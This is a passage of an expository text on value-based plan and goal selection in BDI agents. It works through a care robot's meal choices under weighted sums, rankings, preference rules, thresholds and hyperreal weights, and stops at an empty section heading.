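Jason doesn't understand `VBR(G)`, and Cranefield and colleagues designed it so that Jason doesn't have to. A preprocessor rewrites the program before it runs. It finds every plan that could play a part in achieving *G*, whether directly or through sub-goals, and adds a test to each plan's context condition. The commuter's walking plan from earlier, the first of three plans for getting to work, would become roughly this:

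```
+!get_to_work[choice(C)]
   : (not .ground(C) | C[get_to_work] = 1)
     & distance(work, D) & D < 3 & not raining
   <- !pack_bag[choice(C)]; walk_to(work).
```

The variable `C` holds the solver's answer, which lists the chosen plan's number for each goal. `C[get_to_work]` is shorthand for the entry for getting to work. The new test succeeds if `C` is unset or if its entry for this goal is 1, the number of the walking plan. The plan passes `C` to its sub-goal `pack_bag`, so the solver's answer also determines how the bag gets packed.

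The preprocessor replaces `VBR(get_to_work)` with two steps. The first calls the solver and stores its answer in `C`. The second is the ordinary sub-goal `!get_to_work[choice(C)]`. Jason then looks for plans as usual and takes the first one whose context condition holds. Since the test excludes the plans the solver rejected, only the chosen one is left. If another part of the program calls `!get_to_work` without the solver, `C` is empty, the test always passes, and the agent behaves like an ordinary Jason agent without values.

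This approach needs no new interpreter and keeps the original context conditions in force. If it starts to rain after the solver returns its result but before Jason selects the walking plan, the plan's context condition fails and the commuter doesn't set out on foot.

But then the commuter has no plan, since the solver's answer has excluded driving and the train. Cranefield and colleagues recommend that the recovery plan call the goal again without the solver's answer, so that the agent can try something else. The agent then chooses by the order of plans in the file, which is Jason's default. So after its first choice fails, the agent stops consulting its values unless the programmer makes the recovery plan call the solver again. Calling it again helps if the agent's beliefs have changed, as they have with the rain. If the action failed for a reason that the agent can't represent, the solver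 may well return the same plan.

The preprocessing also has limitations. The agent can't acquire new plans while it runs, because the constraints come from the plan library as it was before the program started. The tree can't contain loops, such as a plan that calls its own goal again. The program can handle an uncertain fact like the weather only if the agent checks it at the start of a plan.

### The reported choice and the printed numbers

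In the first situation that Cranefield and colleagues tested, all four values have equal salience and a target of 100. Their states are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The researchers report that the solver chose local pizza. They don't show the calculation, but working through the printed formula by hand gives a different answer.

Local pizza would change the states to (130, 47, 60, 28.5). Desire is above its target, so it adds nothing to the total. The other shortfalls are 53, 40 and 71.5, whose squares add up to 2,809 + 1,600 + 5,112.25 = 9,521.25. The frozen meal would change the states to (120, 60, 73, 35), with shortfalls of 40, 27 and 65 and a total of 1,600 + 729 + 4,225 = 6,554. The agent aims for the smallest total, so it should serve the frozen meal. Local pizza would even leave the user worse off than before the meal, when the total was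 9,300.

Different saliences wouldn't make the pizza the better choice. Desire starts above its target, so satisfying it further adds no benefit, and the frozen meal is better on all three of the other values. Replacing the square with another function wouldn't change this, as long as larger shortfalls counted for more and surpluses counted for nothing.

The most likely explanation is that the paper lists the four states in the wrong order. Only one of the 24 ways to assign the same four numbers to the four values makes local pizza the best meal: desire 20, health 80, wealth 110 and sustainability 50. The totals for both orders are below.

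| Meal | States as printed (110, 50, 80, 20) | States reordered (20, 80, 110, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Local pizza | 9,521.25 | **5,951.25** |
| Cheap pizza | 11,150 | 7,250 |
| Frozen meal | **6,554** | 6,225 |
| Toast | 7,641 | 7,425 |

The order of the printed numbers is slight further evidence of a misprint. The sequence 110, 50, 80, 20 matches the reordered states if read as wealth, sustainability, health, desire, which is reverse alphabetical order, and software might well have listed the values that way. This could be a coincidence, and a mistake in the code or in the annotations would also explain the mismatch. Neither the official proceedings page for Cranefield and colleagues' paper nor the University of Otago's record of it gives a correction.

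The error doesn't undermine the method, since the formula is well defined and gives a sensible answer for either set of states. But it suggests that people find such answers hard to check by eye, because even in an example with only four meals and four values, a wrong result looks as plausible as a right one.

With the reordered states, the pizza wins because the user has been eating food they don't want. Desire is 80 points short, the largest gap of the four values. Pizza closes 20 points of that gap and the frozen meal closes 10, which gives pizza an advantage of 1,300 on desire. The frozen meal's advantages on health (429), wealth (100) and sustainability (497.25) total 1,026.25, so pizza wins by about 274.

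The result here depends on squaring the shortfalls. If the agent just added them up, it would choose the frozen meal, which leaves a total shortfall of 115 points, over the local pizza, which leaves 134.5. Cranefield and colleagues let the programmer replace the square with another function. But the choice of function determines how much the worst-off value counts compared with the others. That choice is itself a value judgment, and a user wouldn't find it in the robot's targets and saliences. Some other designs avoid the question by ranking values instead of adding them up.

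### A request for pizza

Because the agent treats the user's wishes as a quantity with a target, it can oddly give no weight to a request. Suppose the user has had several favourite meals in a row, so that desire really is at 110, and now asks for a pizza. The request gives the agent no further reason to choose pizza, however high the salience of desire, because the agent multiplies that salience by zero.

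This seems reasonable for pleasure, since a fourth treat in a row matters less than the first. But the concrete value in the tree is following the user's decision, and it is much less clear that a user can have enough of this. A person whose helper did as asked on Monday has just as much right to decide on Tuesday. A programmer could set the target for desire so high that the user never reaches it, but then the shortfall would always be large and, because it is squared, desire would dominate nearly every decision. A more natural solution is to remove explicit requests from the sum, treat them as instructions, and use the formula only when the user has expressed no wish.

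### The other three situations

Cranefield and colleagues also describe three situations in words, without giving the states. In the first, all four values are equally important and the best choice is the frozen meal. The formula gives the same result. With equal saliences and every state at 50, for example, the frozen meal has the lowest total, at 7,674, followed by toast at 9,126, local pizza at 10,331.25 and cheap pizza at 10,550.

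When wealth overrides everything else, the best choice is toast, because it costs 1 point of wealth and every other meal costs more.

In the remaining situation, wealth is somewhat more important than the other values, sustainability doesn't matter at all, and the reported choice is the cheap pizza because it saves money. It does save money compared with the local pizza, but it lowers wealth by 10 points and the frozen meal lowers it by only 7. Giving wealth more weight therefore favors the frozen meal. The frozen meal is also healthier, so the cheap pizza can beat it only on desire.

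The reported choice therefore requires desire to matter much more than health, as it does when health is already at its target. With equal saliences for desire, health and wealth, none for sustainability, and states of 50 for desire, 100 for health and 48 for wealth, the cheap pizza has a total of 4,769, against 4,934 for toast, 5,081 for the frozen meal and 6,093 for the local pizza. Wealth is slightly more important than desire here, as the description requires. So the reported result is possible, but the explanation given for it leaves out the main condition, that desire must matter much more than health. If health were as far below its target as desire is, the frozen meal would beat the cheap pizza.

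An agent that told its user "I chose this pizza because you care about money" would make the same omission. The user might reasonably ask why it hadn't served the cheaper frozen meal.

### Five dinners in a row

Each meal changes the priorities for the next, which is what most distinguishes this design from a fixed set of weights. The four situations don't show this because each is a single decision. We can work out a short sequence from the printed numbers, starting from the reordered states, keeping the saliences equal, using the average figures for the weather, and ignoring decay and income.

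| Dinner | States before it (desire, health, wealth, sustainability) | Best meal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (20, 80, 110, 50) | Local pizza |
| 2 | (40, 77, 90, 58.5) | Frozen meal |
| 3 | (50, 87, 83, 73.5) | Frozen meal |
| 4 | (60, 97, 76, 88.5) | Frozen meal |
| 5 | (70, 107, 69, 103.5) | Toast |

The pizza on the first evening uses up the spare money and makes desire less urgent, so on the second evening the robot chooses the frozen meal, which scores 3,660 against 4,265. Two more frozen meals bring health and sustainability above their targets. By the fifth evening wealth has the largest shortfall, and the robot serves toast to save money, since the user is healthy enough that one poor meal will do little harm.

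Nobody changed the robot's weights or code during the week. A robot that gave each meal a fixed rank or a constant utility would have served the same meal every evening.

Every meal in this sequence costs money and no plan in the tree earns any, so wealth can only fall. If nothing else raised it, its shortfall would eventually outweigh every other value's and the robot would serve toast indefinitely. A programmer therefore has to separately link the state of wealth to the user's actual bank balance, including the monthly pension. Health is harder to track because the robot has no balance to read. If it relies on the annotations alone, it will add 10 points for each frozen meal even if the user feeds the meal to the dog.

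### The reported test

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on this one scenario. They encoded the goal-plan tree in MATLAB, a program for numerical computing, and passed the resulting problem to MOSEK, a commercial solver. Even with only four meals to choose from, the problem had 194 variables and 370 constraints. MOSEK took an average of 0.2324 seconds over ten runs on an ordinary laptop-class processor of the time.

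A quarter of a second is fast enough for a robot that decides on dinner once a day, but it would be slow for an agent that had to choose a plan many times a second. The figure covers only the solver's running time, and it can't show how that time grows with the size of the tree or how sensitive the choice is to the annotations. The researchers left scalability and use in other domains to future work.

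The experiment involved no users, so no elderly person set a target, ate a meal or judged whether the robot had chosen well. The researchers wrote the annotations themselves and reported which meal the solver picked. Such an experiment can show that the method runs and that different priorities lead to different meals. To find out whether the method serves a person's values better than a sensible ordering of the file, someone would have to run both programs for the same people and ask which meals they preferred.

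## Ranking values instead of adding them up

A care robot that minimises a weighted sum will give up a little of the user's health for enough of something else. This is probably harmless at dinner. But a robot that handles medicines or knows its user's secrets would treat life and privacy in the same way, and there is a short argument that it shouldn't:

1. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one value makes up for any loss in another.
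2. For some values, no gain elsewhere makes up for a loss.
3. A weighted sum therefore misrepresents those values.

The law on torture illustrates the second premise. As Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) point out in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, international law forbids a state to torture anyone even if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe. Someone who agrees with that ban is doing more than giving torture a very large negative weight, which a big enough catastrophe could still outweigh.

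The first premise is not quite true of the formula that Cranefield and colleagues use. Raising a value above its target adds nothing, so gains in one value can offset only a limited loss in another. Suppose desire is 80 points short of its target, health is 20 points short, and the two have equal salience. Satisfying desire completely lowers the total by 6,400, which is enough to offset a loss of about 62 points of health. This limit doesn't answer the objection, though, because the robot would still trade away small amounts of health. At these levels it would give up one point of health for about a quarter of a point of desire.

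The usual reply is that an agent trades values off anyway whenever it has to act. The robot has to serve something, and every meal is worse than some other meal on at least one value. *Value-Based Reasoning in Autonomous Agents* (Zurek and Mokkas, 2021) grants that different values are incompatible in theory, but observes that people compare them in practice. Even people who call life priceless drive to the shop for a cake, although every car journey carries a small risk of killing someone.

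This reply shows that every choice means giving something up, but not that the agent exchanges one value for another at a fixed rate. Several designs don't use one.

### Dominance and strict ranking

The most cautious rule rejects an option only if another option dominates it, meaning that the other is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. None of the care robot's four meals dominates another. The local pizza comes closest, since it matches the cheap pizza on desire and is better for health and sustainability, but it costs more.

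The rule is more useful if the robot ignores surpluses. When desire is already above its target, the frozen meal dominates both pizzas, so the robot only has to choose between the frozen meal and toast. But dominance becomes rarer as the list of values grows. If two options had random, independent scores on four values, the chance that one dominated the other would be one in eight. With Schwartz's ten values, it would be one in 512.

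An agent that ranks its values strictly nearly always reaches a decision. It picks the option that is best on the most important value and uses the next value only to break a tie, much as alphabetical order depends on the second letter only when the first letters match.

| Value ranked first | Meal chosen |
|---|---|
| Desire | Local pizza if health or sustainability is second; cheap pizza if wealth is second |
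| Health | Frozen meal |
| Wealth | Toast |
| Sustainability | Toast |

There are 24 ways to rank four values, and half of them make the robot choose toast, the least healthy of the four meals. When wealth ranks first, the robot chooses toast over the frozen meal, giving up 20 points of health to save 6 points of wealth, and it would give up just as much health to save a tenth of a point.

Lower-ranked values matter only when there is a tie, and the only tie for first place here exists because both pizzas score a round 20 for desire. If more careful measurement of the user's tastes gave 20.1 for one pizza and 19.9 for the other, a robot that ranks desire first would ignore health, wealth and sustainability, even though the user cares about them.

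A strict ranking can be hard to tell apart from a sum with a large weight. If the robot adds up the changes in the four values and multiplies wealth by 4, it picks toast, just as it would if wealth were ranked first. But suppose someone adds a fifth meal that lowers wealth by 2 points and raises the other three values by a total of 20. The new meal scores 12 on the weighted sum and toast scores 11, so the robot would pick the new meal if it used the sum and toast if it used the ranking. A programmer could raise the weight again, but for any finite weight, someone could later add a meal that makes the two methods disagree.

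An obvious fix is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make preferences circular. Suppose the robot ranks health above wealth, but decides on wealth when two meals' health scores differ by less than 3 points. It can serve soup (health +10, wealth −6), an omelette (+8, −4) or a sandwich (+6, −2). The omelette beats the soup because their health scores are close and it costs less. The sandwich beats the omelette for the same reason. But the soup beats the sandwich because it is 4 points healthier. Each meal loses to another, so the robot has no best meal.

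### Preference rules

A programmer can also skip the complete ranking and write rules of the form "prefer A to B" only for the pairs that seem clear. The rules must not rank anything above itself (the relation must be irreflexive), and no chain of preferences may lead back to its starting point.

These conditions guarantee that a finite menu has at least one meal that no other meal beats. An agent can find one by starting with any meal and switching to another whenever the rules rank it higher. Without a cycle, the agent can't return to a meal it has left, so it eventually stops at one that nothing beats. There may be several such meals, because the rules can leave some pairs uncompared.

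A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a compact way to write preferences as rules. Each rule says which setting of one feature the agent prefers, sometimes under a condition, and always with everything else equal. In an example from *Declarative Preferences in Reactive BDI Agents* (Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2020), players who say they prefer victory to loss don't mean that victory matters more than everything else. A conditional rule might be that a player who is losing prefers to enjoy the game. The researchers chose CP-nets partly because what people say they prefer is difficult to translate into utilities.

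The method compares all the plans before the agent starts. The programmer supplies the preferences and a list of the usual effects of each basic action, such as having a ticket after buying one. A compiler works out the outcomes each plan could have in different circumstances, sorts the plans from best to worst, and writes a new program with the plans in that order. Jason can run the result without modification. The order of the plans in the file still decides which one the agent uses, but the source program now contains the reasons for that order. If the doctor recommends more exercise, the programmer can change one preference and recompile instead of reordering forty sets of plans by hand.

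*Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2022), from the same team, moves the comparison to run time. An agent uses preferences to fill in the details of a vague goal such as "order a meal". It can choose between two soups, two main courses and two wines, which makes eight possible meals. In a French restaurant it prefers fish to meat. With fish it prefers vegetable soup, and with vegetable soup it prefers red wine, so it orders all three. In an Italian restaurant it prefers meat, and so chooses fish soup and white wine. Changing the agent's belief about which restaurant it is in changes every part of the order, although the program contains no weights.

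The agent compares every meal with every other, so the number of checks is at most the number of rules times the square of the number of options. With six rules, eight meals need at most 384 checks and eighty meals at most 38,400. If the rules contradict each other and every option loses to some other, the agent takes the first applicable option, which is the usual default.

CP-nets can reproduce both dominance and strict ranking. Suppose the care robot's only rules are that more of each value is better, all else being equal. Chained together, these rules amount to dominance, so all four meals remain options. The 2022 program also allows rules that hold "regardless of" other features. If more health is better regardless of the other three values, the robot serves the frozen meal, as it would under a strict ranking with health on top.

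The main advantage of ranking is that the order can depend on conditions. A programmer can put health first only while the user is ill, and desire first at other times. A healthy user then gets a pizza, but the rules don't determine which of the two, because neither is better on every remaining value. So the agent takes whichever comes first in the file.

### Good enough on every value

Someone has to supply the rules and rankings an agent uses. Zurek and Mokkas build on an earlier model by Zurek that compared values using a strict partial order, which is an irreflexive and transitive relation that can leave some pairs uncompared. The programmer had to specify how the agent compares whole sets of values, each promoted to some degree, and most real decisions required too many comparisons to write down. Zurek and Mokkas therefore went back to using numbers.

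In their model, an option promotes each value to a level that starts at 0 and can approach 1 but never reach it. A weight function then adjusts the level, because the importance of a value can depend on how much of it there is. For a mobile device, their function turns a battery level of 20% into 0.02 and a level of 40% into 0.34, so an option that nearly drains the battery gets almost no credit for what is left. The agent combines two adjusted levels *a* and *b* by the formula

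$$a + b - ab$$

and adds further values in the same way. In their example, staying at home scores 0.5 for productivity and 0.4 for saving money, which gives 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7. A party scores 0.6 for fun and 0.4 for seeing friends, which gives 0.76, so the agent goes to the party.

This formula also trades values off, but it oddly favours options that are excellent in one respect, even if they are useless in another. Maximising it is the same as minimising (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which is small whenever either level is close to 1. An option with levels of 0.9 and 0 scores 0.9, while an option with 0.6 on both scores only 0.84. The squared shortfalls in the pizza robot instead favour whichever value is worst off.

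The model's thresholds address the objection to sums. An agent can have an "abstract goal", a minimum level for each of several values. For example, John is thirsty in a bar and cares about happiness and frugality. Staying thirsty doesn't make him happy enough, and two beers cost too much, but one beer meets both minimums, so he orders one. With another kind of goal, the agent maximises one chosen value once all the minimums are met. No amount of happiness can make up for falling below the minimum for frugality, but above the minimums the agent can trade one value against another.

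Suppose the robot choosing among the four meals may not lower health by more than 5 points or wealth by more than 10. Toast fails on health and the local pizza fails on wealth. If the robot then maximises desire, it chooses the cheap pizza over the frozen meal. Tightening the health limit by one point, to 4, also excludes the cheap pizza, so the robot chooses the frozen meal instead. If the robot may not lower health at all or spend more than 5 points of wealth, no meal passes. Thresholds therefore need a fallback, unlike a weighted sum, which always returns an answer. Zurek and Mokkas suggest, as future work, minimums that depend on the levels of other values, so that the agent could accept a slightly lower level of one value for a large gain in another. That would solve the problem by again letting the agent trade values against each other.

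*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) uses thresholds to restrict which actions an agent may take. It builds on STRIPS, a classic planning language that describes an action by the facts it requires and the facts it makes true or false. The paper's version, STRIPS-VFR (for "value-based formal reasoning"), gives each fact a score for each value. The agent has a minimum score for each value and accepts a fact only if its scores meet every minimum.

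In Wyner and colleagues' worked example, the agent requires a score of at least 1 on the first value and at least 2 on the second. Fact *p1* scores 2 and 1, so it fails on the second value. Facts *p2* (2 and 2), *p3* (3 and 2) and *p4* (1 and 3) all pass. The agent starts in a situation where *p1* and *p2* are true and wants to make *p4* true. It may use an action that produces *p3* and then one that produces *p4*. It may not use a shortcut that produces *p4* together with *p1*, although ordinary STRIPS would allow it. Wyner and colleagues wrote this example in Prolog, a logic programming language, and the program rejected the shortcut as intended.

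Wyner and colleagues' basic rule covers only what the agent brings about. In one permitted plan, *p1* is true at the start and no step removes it. A stricter version requires an action to remove any unacceptable fact that it takes as a precondition. They connect the design with satisficing consequentialism, the view that an agent may choose consequences that are good enough rather than the best available. Philosophers developed that view because the demand to always do the best seemed excessive.

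The design has no rule for choosing between two acceptable actions. For example, it would permit both the cheap pizza and the frozen meal under the first pair of limits above. A more serious weakness is that a fact with no score passes automatically, so an agent will accept any side effect that nobody thought to score.

### Infinite weights

*Integrating Quantitative and Qualitative Reasoning for Value Alignment* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to weigh values numerically without assuming that enough of one value can always make up for the loss of another. It represents values with hyperreal numbers, which include the ordinary numbers, infinitesimals (closer to zero than any nonzero ordinary number) and infinite numbers (larger than every ordinary number). One scale can then hold both values that can be traded off against each other and values that can't. Weights can also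 be zero, for values the agent doesn't care about, or negative, for values it opposes.

The infinity sign would not work as a weight. As Forethought's *Evaluating the Infinite* explains, a number system with a single positive infinity makes all infinitely valuable things equal, so saving two lives would count the same as saving one. If *ω* is an infinite hyperreal number, however, 2*ω* is larger than *ω*, and *ω* + 1 lies between them. Szabo and his co-authors preferred the hyperreals to other systems with infinite numbers because the transfer principle ensures that the ordinary rules of arithmetic still hold. Using hyperreals in decisions also has some theoretical support. According to *Using Participants' Utility Functions to Compare Versions of Differential Privacy* (2023), Herzberg proved that hyperreal utilities can represent any preferences that satisfy certain axioms.

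To see how this works, suppose the user has a dangerous nut allergy and the frozen meal contains nuts. Give safety the weight *ω*, score it −1 for a meal with nuts and 0 otherwise, and simply add up the changes in the four other values:

- Frozen meal: −1 × *ω* + 28
- Toast: 0 × *ω* + 14
- Local pizza: 0 × *ω* + 5.5

The agent chooses toast. It would reject the frozen meal even if that meal had a million ordinary points, and it uses ordinary points to choose between the two safe meals.

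*The Archimedean trap* (2020) raises a practical difficulty for agents that learn from hyperreal rewards. The usual construction of these numbers depends on an object that logicians have proved to exist but nobody can explicitly construct. The meal example doesn't need the full system. A program can store each score as two ordinary numbers, compare the first, and compare the second only if the first are equal. The infinite weight is therefore a strict ranking with two levels, with safety on top and the sum of the other values below. This is better than ranking all five values one by one, because the other four can still compensate for each other, but it has the same problem with ties.

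Suppose now that none of the meals is supposed to contain nuts, but each might contain traces. The chance of a fatal reaction is one in a million for toast, two in a million for the frozen meal and three in a million for the local pizza. The expected scores are:

- Frozen meal: −0.000002 × *ω* + 28
- Toast: −0.000001 × *ω* + 14
- Local pizza: −0.000003 × *ω* + 5.5

The robot chooses toast again, this time because of a one-in-a-million difference in risk. Infinity multiplied by any ordinary probability above zero is still infinite, so the ordinary points matter only if two meals carry exactly the same risk. The robot would empty the user's savings account to reduce the risk by another billionth. The user's tastes, money and general health would hardly ever affect its choice of meal.

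Large finite numbers can cause the same trouble. Szabo and colleagues (2023) describe a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. A collapsed person is visible in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are behind the closed door on the left. The robot gives 99% credence to a moral view that counts expected lives, under which the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. It gives 1% credence to a view that treats rescuing a person in immediate danger as an absolute duty, under which the left room scores −10,000 and the right room −1,000. Weighting each score by its credence gives −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot chooses the right room solely because of the view to which it gives 1% credence.

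Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism, and they prove that a weighted sum is vulnerable to it however low the credence is, because the stakes can always be higher. They propose leaving out the most extreme scores at each end, up to a fixed share of the credence, before averaging. With a share of 10%, the robot ignores the absolute duty and goes left. They also propose using the median, which is immune to fanaticism but lets a view with slightly more than half the credence overrule all others, however high the stakes are on those other views.

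These remedies are for disagreement between moral views, and applying them to physical risks would be dangerous. For example, a care robot that left out the worst tenth of possible outcomes would ignore a 9% chance that a meal would kill the user.

A limit on risk works better for the allergy. If the robot accepts any meal with a risk below five in a million, all three pass, and it chooses the frozen meal on ordinary points. But eating three such meals a day, at a risk of two in a million each, gives about a 1 in 460 chance of a fatal reaction within a year. The programmer would therefore need to set a yearly limit as well as a limit for each meal, and the robot would have to track the total.

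## Adopting or dropping goals because of values

Weighted sums, rankings and thresholds all compare ways of achieving a goal that the agent already has. They don't determine whether it should have the goal at all. Cranefield and colleagues include which tasks a robot should be allowed to perform in their list of ethical questions about care robots, but their plan selector runs only after the robot has committed to a goal.

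### The least bad way to steal a chocolate

In an example from Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo's *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*, Max wants a chocolate, and the only way to get one is to steal Mary's. If honesty matters more to him than chocolate, he should drop the goal.

Their agent scores each plan by the emotions it would lead to: joy at reaching a goal, distress at making another goal impossible, pride at restoring a value, and self-reproach at violating one. Their equations amount to

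$$u = \frac{P}{E} \times (\text{joy} + \text{pride} - \text{distress} - \text{self-reproach})$$

where *P* is the plan's chance of success and *E* is the effort it takes. Joy and distress depend on how important the goals are. Pride and self-reproach depend on how important the value is to the agent plus how widely society shares it.

Suppose the chocolate has an importance of 0.6, and honesty has an importance of 0.9 to Max and a social score of 0.8. Snatching the chocolate has a 90% chance of success and takes 1 unit of effort, so it scores 0.9 × (0.6 − 1.7) = −0.99. Doing nothing would score 0, so Max should do nothing. But the printed algorithm starts with the lowest possible score as the one to beat and accepts any plan that beats it, so Max steals the chocolate if that is the only plan.

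Max's choice between two thefts would be even stranger, because when the bracket is negative, a lower chance of success and a higher effort both bring the score closer to zero. An elaborate theft with a 30% chance of success and three times the effort scores −0.11, so Max would prefer it to snatching. Starting the algorithm at 0 solves both problems, because *P* and *E* can't turn a negative score into a positive one.

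If Max can also ask Mary for the chocolate, he should keep the goal. Asking violates no value, so even with a 20% chance of success it scores 0.12. The agent therefore has to look at least roughly at the plans for a goal before deciding whether to have it. Battaglino and colleagues expand each plan only partly to save computation, so their agent could adopt a goal whose worst effects are in details it hasn't worked out yet.

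Doing nothing can affect values, so its score shouldn't always be zero. A care robot that rejected every meal option because each one lowers some value would leave its user hungry. The programmer has to annotate the effects of inaction as well as those of the plans.

### Values that start goals

A value can also give an agent a goal that nobody asked it to pursue. In Battaglino and colleagues' design, each value has violation conditions, and the value is "at stake" whenever the agent believes one of them holds. The agent then adopts the goal of re-establishing the value. For example, a robber attacks an old lady to steal her necklace, which puts honesty at stake, so the agent Max adopts the goal of re-establishing honesty and stops the robber.

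Every goal in this design also has conditions for adopting it, for counting it as achieved and for giving it up as impossible. These conditions are separate from the plans. If Max's first attempt to stop the robber fails, he keeps the goal and looks for another plan, unless one of the conditions for giving up holds. Battaglino and colleagues had not implemented or tested the model when they published it.

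A program that stores the shortfall of each value can adopt a goal when a shortfall passes a set threshold. For example, a care robot might adopt the goal of getting its user out for a walk whenever health is more than 20 points below its target. A designer can also separate needs from values, so that needs produce goals and values set their priority. A smoker's craving gives him the goal of having a cigarette, and the value he places on other people's health may make him go outside first.

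Writing the conditions is the hard part. Heidari, Jensen and Dignum point out in *Simulations with Values* that Schwartz's values are too abstract to link directly to particular choices, and that no widely applicable method exists for translating them into concrete ones. If a condition is too broad, the agent will keep adopting goals about matters that don't concern it. For example, if any theft puts honesty at stake, an agent that reads the news will adopt a new goal for every burglary it reads about.

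### Filtering desires before the agent commits to them

In the ordinary BDI loop, as Agiollo and Omicini describe it, only realistic and achievable desires become intentions. Stealing the chocolate is both, so it passes this filter. A value filter would also test whether the desire is worth pursuing.

Such a test fits easily into existing designs. According to *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (2015), a BDI agent typically has its desires and intentions defined in advance, and the system checks only afterwards whether they are consistent. Values can be part of that check, which can then remove a desire or lower its priority but can't produce a new one.

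*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) treats values and desires as competing motives. It gives the agent a "degree of morality", a whole number that determines where its desires rank among its values. If a cleaning robot ranks safety first, privacy second and quiet third, its degree of morality can be from 1 to 4. At 4, its desire to finish the vacuuming ranks below all three values, so it stops when the user takes a nap. At lower degrees, the desire ranks higher and the robot may carry on vacuuming. The paper recommends restricting this range in many applications so that a robot's goal can't override its safety values.

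Once the agent has ranked its desires and values, it treats both as conditions that it tries to make true over the whole course of events. A value can therefore be a standing goal, such as "the user always has 200 euros for emergencies". An agent that only reacts will start saving when the balance drops below 200 euros. An agent that looks ahead will also refuse to buy a 300-euro armchair when the balance is 400 euros, without a separate mechanism for refusing goals. But the agent has to keep checking a standing goal, because such a goal is never finished.

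### Separate units joined by bridge rules

An agent that combines these methods has to handle several kinds of information that follow different rules. A multi-context agent keeps beliefs, desires and intentions in separate units, or "contexts", each with its own language, axioms and inference rules. Bridge rules connect the units by taking premises from one or more of them and adding a conclusion to another. For example, if the desire unit contains "be at work" and the belief unit contains "the train goes to work", a bridge rule could add "take the train" to the intention unit.

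In *A graded BDI agent model to represent and reason about preferences*, Casali, Godo and Sierra give beliefs, desires and intentions degrees between 0 and 1. In their example, María wants a short holiday, and she desires a mountain resort to degree 0.8 and rafting to degree 0.6. Her desire for "mountains or rafting" is only 0.6, because she would have to be content with whichever she got. A program needs different rules for beliefs, because rain or snow is at least as probable as rain alone.

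Desires also have a separate degree of rejection. María rejects travelling more than 1,000 kilometres to degree 0.7, so she both desires a distant mountain resort (0.8) and rejects it (0.7). If the program stored only the difference, 0.1, she would seem almost indifferent to the resort.

Later María breaks her ankle and rejects climbing to degree 1, but the agent still records a strong desire for it. Casali and colleagues offer three consistency schemes, and the programmer chooses which one the agent uses. One allows the desire and the rejection to coexist. Another limits the sum of their degrees to 1, and the strictest forbids any desire for something that María rejects to any degree. Under the last two schemes, the agent has to revise its desires, for instance by deleting the one for climbing. Casali and colleagues left the general process of revision to future work.

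A bridge rule then works out how strongly the agent should intend to reach a goal by a particular plan:

$$\text{intention} = h\big(r \times (u(d) - c)\big)$$

Here *d* is the degree of desire, *u(d)* is what the user would pay to satisfy it, *c* is the cost of the plan, *r* is the probability that the result will satisfy the user, and *h* rescales the value to between 0 and 1. Suppose María would pay 950 dollars for a mountain holiday with rafting, which she desires to degree 0.95, and 800 for one without rafting. The holiday with rafting costs 500 and has an 80% chance of satisfying her, which gives 0.8 × (950 − 500) = 360. The one without costs 300 and has a 90% chance, which gives 0.9 × (800 − 300) = 450, so the agent books the holiday without rafting.

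This rule overvalues goals that are unlikely to succeed, because it multiplies the cost by *r* as well as the benefit. If a 500-dollar trip has a 10% chance of giving María something she would pay 900 dollars for, the rule gives 0.1 × 400 = 40, so an agent that adopted every goal with a positive result would book the trip. But María pays the 500 dollars whether or not she enjoys the trip, so she should expect to lose 410 dollars.

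The agent can refuse through its planning unit, which considers only desires above a threshold and leaves out plans whose results the user strongly rejects. If nothing passes these filters, the agent has no plan to carry out. Casali and colleagues built a prototype tourism recommender on this model and called its initial experimental results encouraging.

### A unit for values

*Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, added two units to this design, one for the norms in force and one for those that currently apply. Its bridge rules can turn a norm into a desire to comply with it. Criado then worked with Szabo and Such on adding an explicit representation of values to a normative agent of this kind. Their aim was to explore how agents can reason about a society's norms in a value-aligned way, according to the UKRI Centre for Doctoral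 Training in Safe and Trusted AI (*Paper by Jason Szabo on importance of values and norms*, 2020).

The following rule illustrates how a value unit can affect goal adoption, but it is not from their paper. *D*, *B*, *V* and *I* stand for the desire, belief, value and intention units.

$$\frac{D:(g,\,d)\qquad B:(g \to s,\ p)\qquad V:\mathrm{demotes}(s,\,v,\,m)\qquad V:\mathrm{weight}(v,\,w)}{I:\mathrm{candidate}(g,\ d - p \times m \times w)}$$

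The premises are above the line and the conclusion is below it. The agent desires goal *g* to degree *d* and believes with probability *p* that achieving it will bring about situation *s*. The value unit records that *s* demotes value *v* by *m*, and that *v* has weight *w*. The goal becomes a candidate for intention, with its degree reduced by the expected damage to the value. Suppose the agent adopts only candidates with a degree above 0.2.

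A daughter asks her father's care robot what the doctor told him. The robot's desire to tell her has degree 0.6. It believes with probability 0.9 that telling her would reveal the diagnosis without her father's consent. Doing so would demote privacy by 0.8, and privacy has a weight of 0.7. The goal of telling her therefore has degree 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.096, and the robot doesn't adopt it. That evening the father mentions that he doesn't mind her knowing. The probability drops to 0.1 and the goal's degree rises to 0.544, so the robot adopts the goal and tells her.

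After the robot declined to act on the daughter's request, the desire stayed in its own unit, so she didn't have to ask again. A program that deleted refused goals would have lost the request.

But under this rule, a strong enough desire can still outweigh privacy. If the daughter's insistence raises that desire to 0.8, the degree becomes 0.296 and the robot tells her without her father's consent. To prevent this, the programmer would need a rule that blocks the goal however strong the desire is.

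The order in which the rules run also matters. Casali and colleagues note that any reasonable implementation needs a strategy for coordinating the rules inside the units with those between them. If the robot acts before its belief unit has registered that the father withdrew his consent, it will tell the daughter anyway.

### Values against commitment

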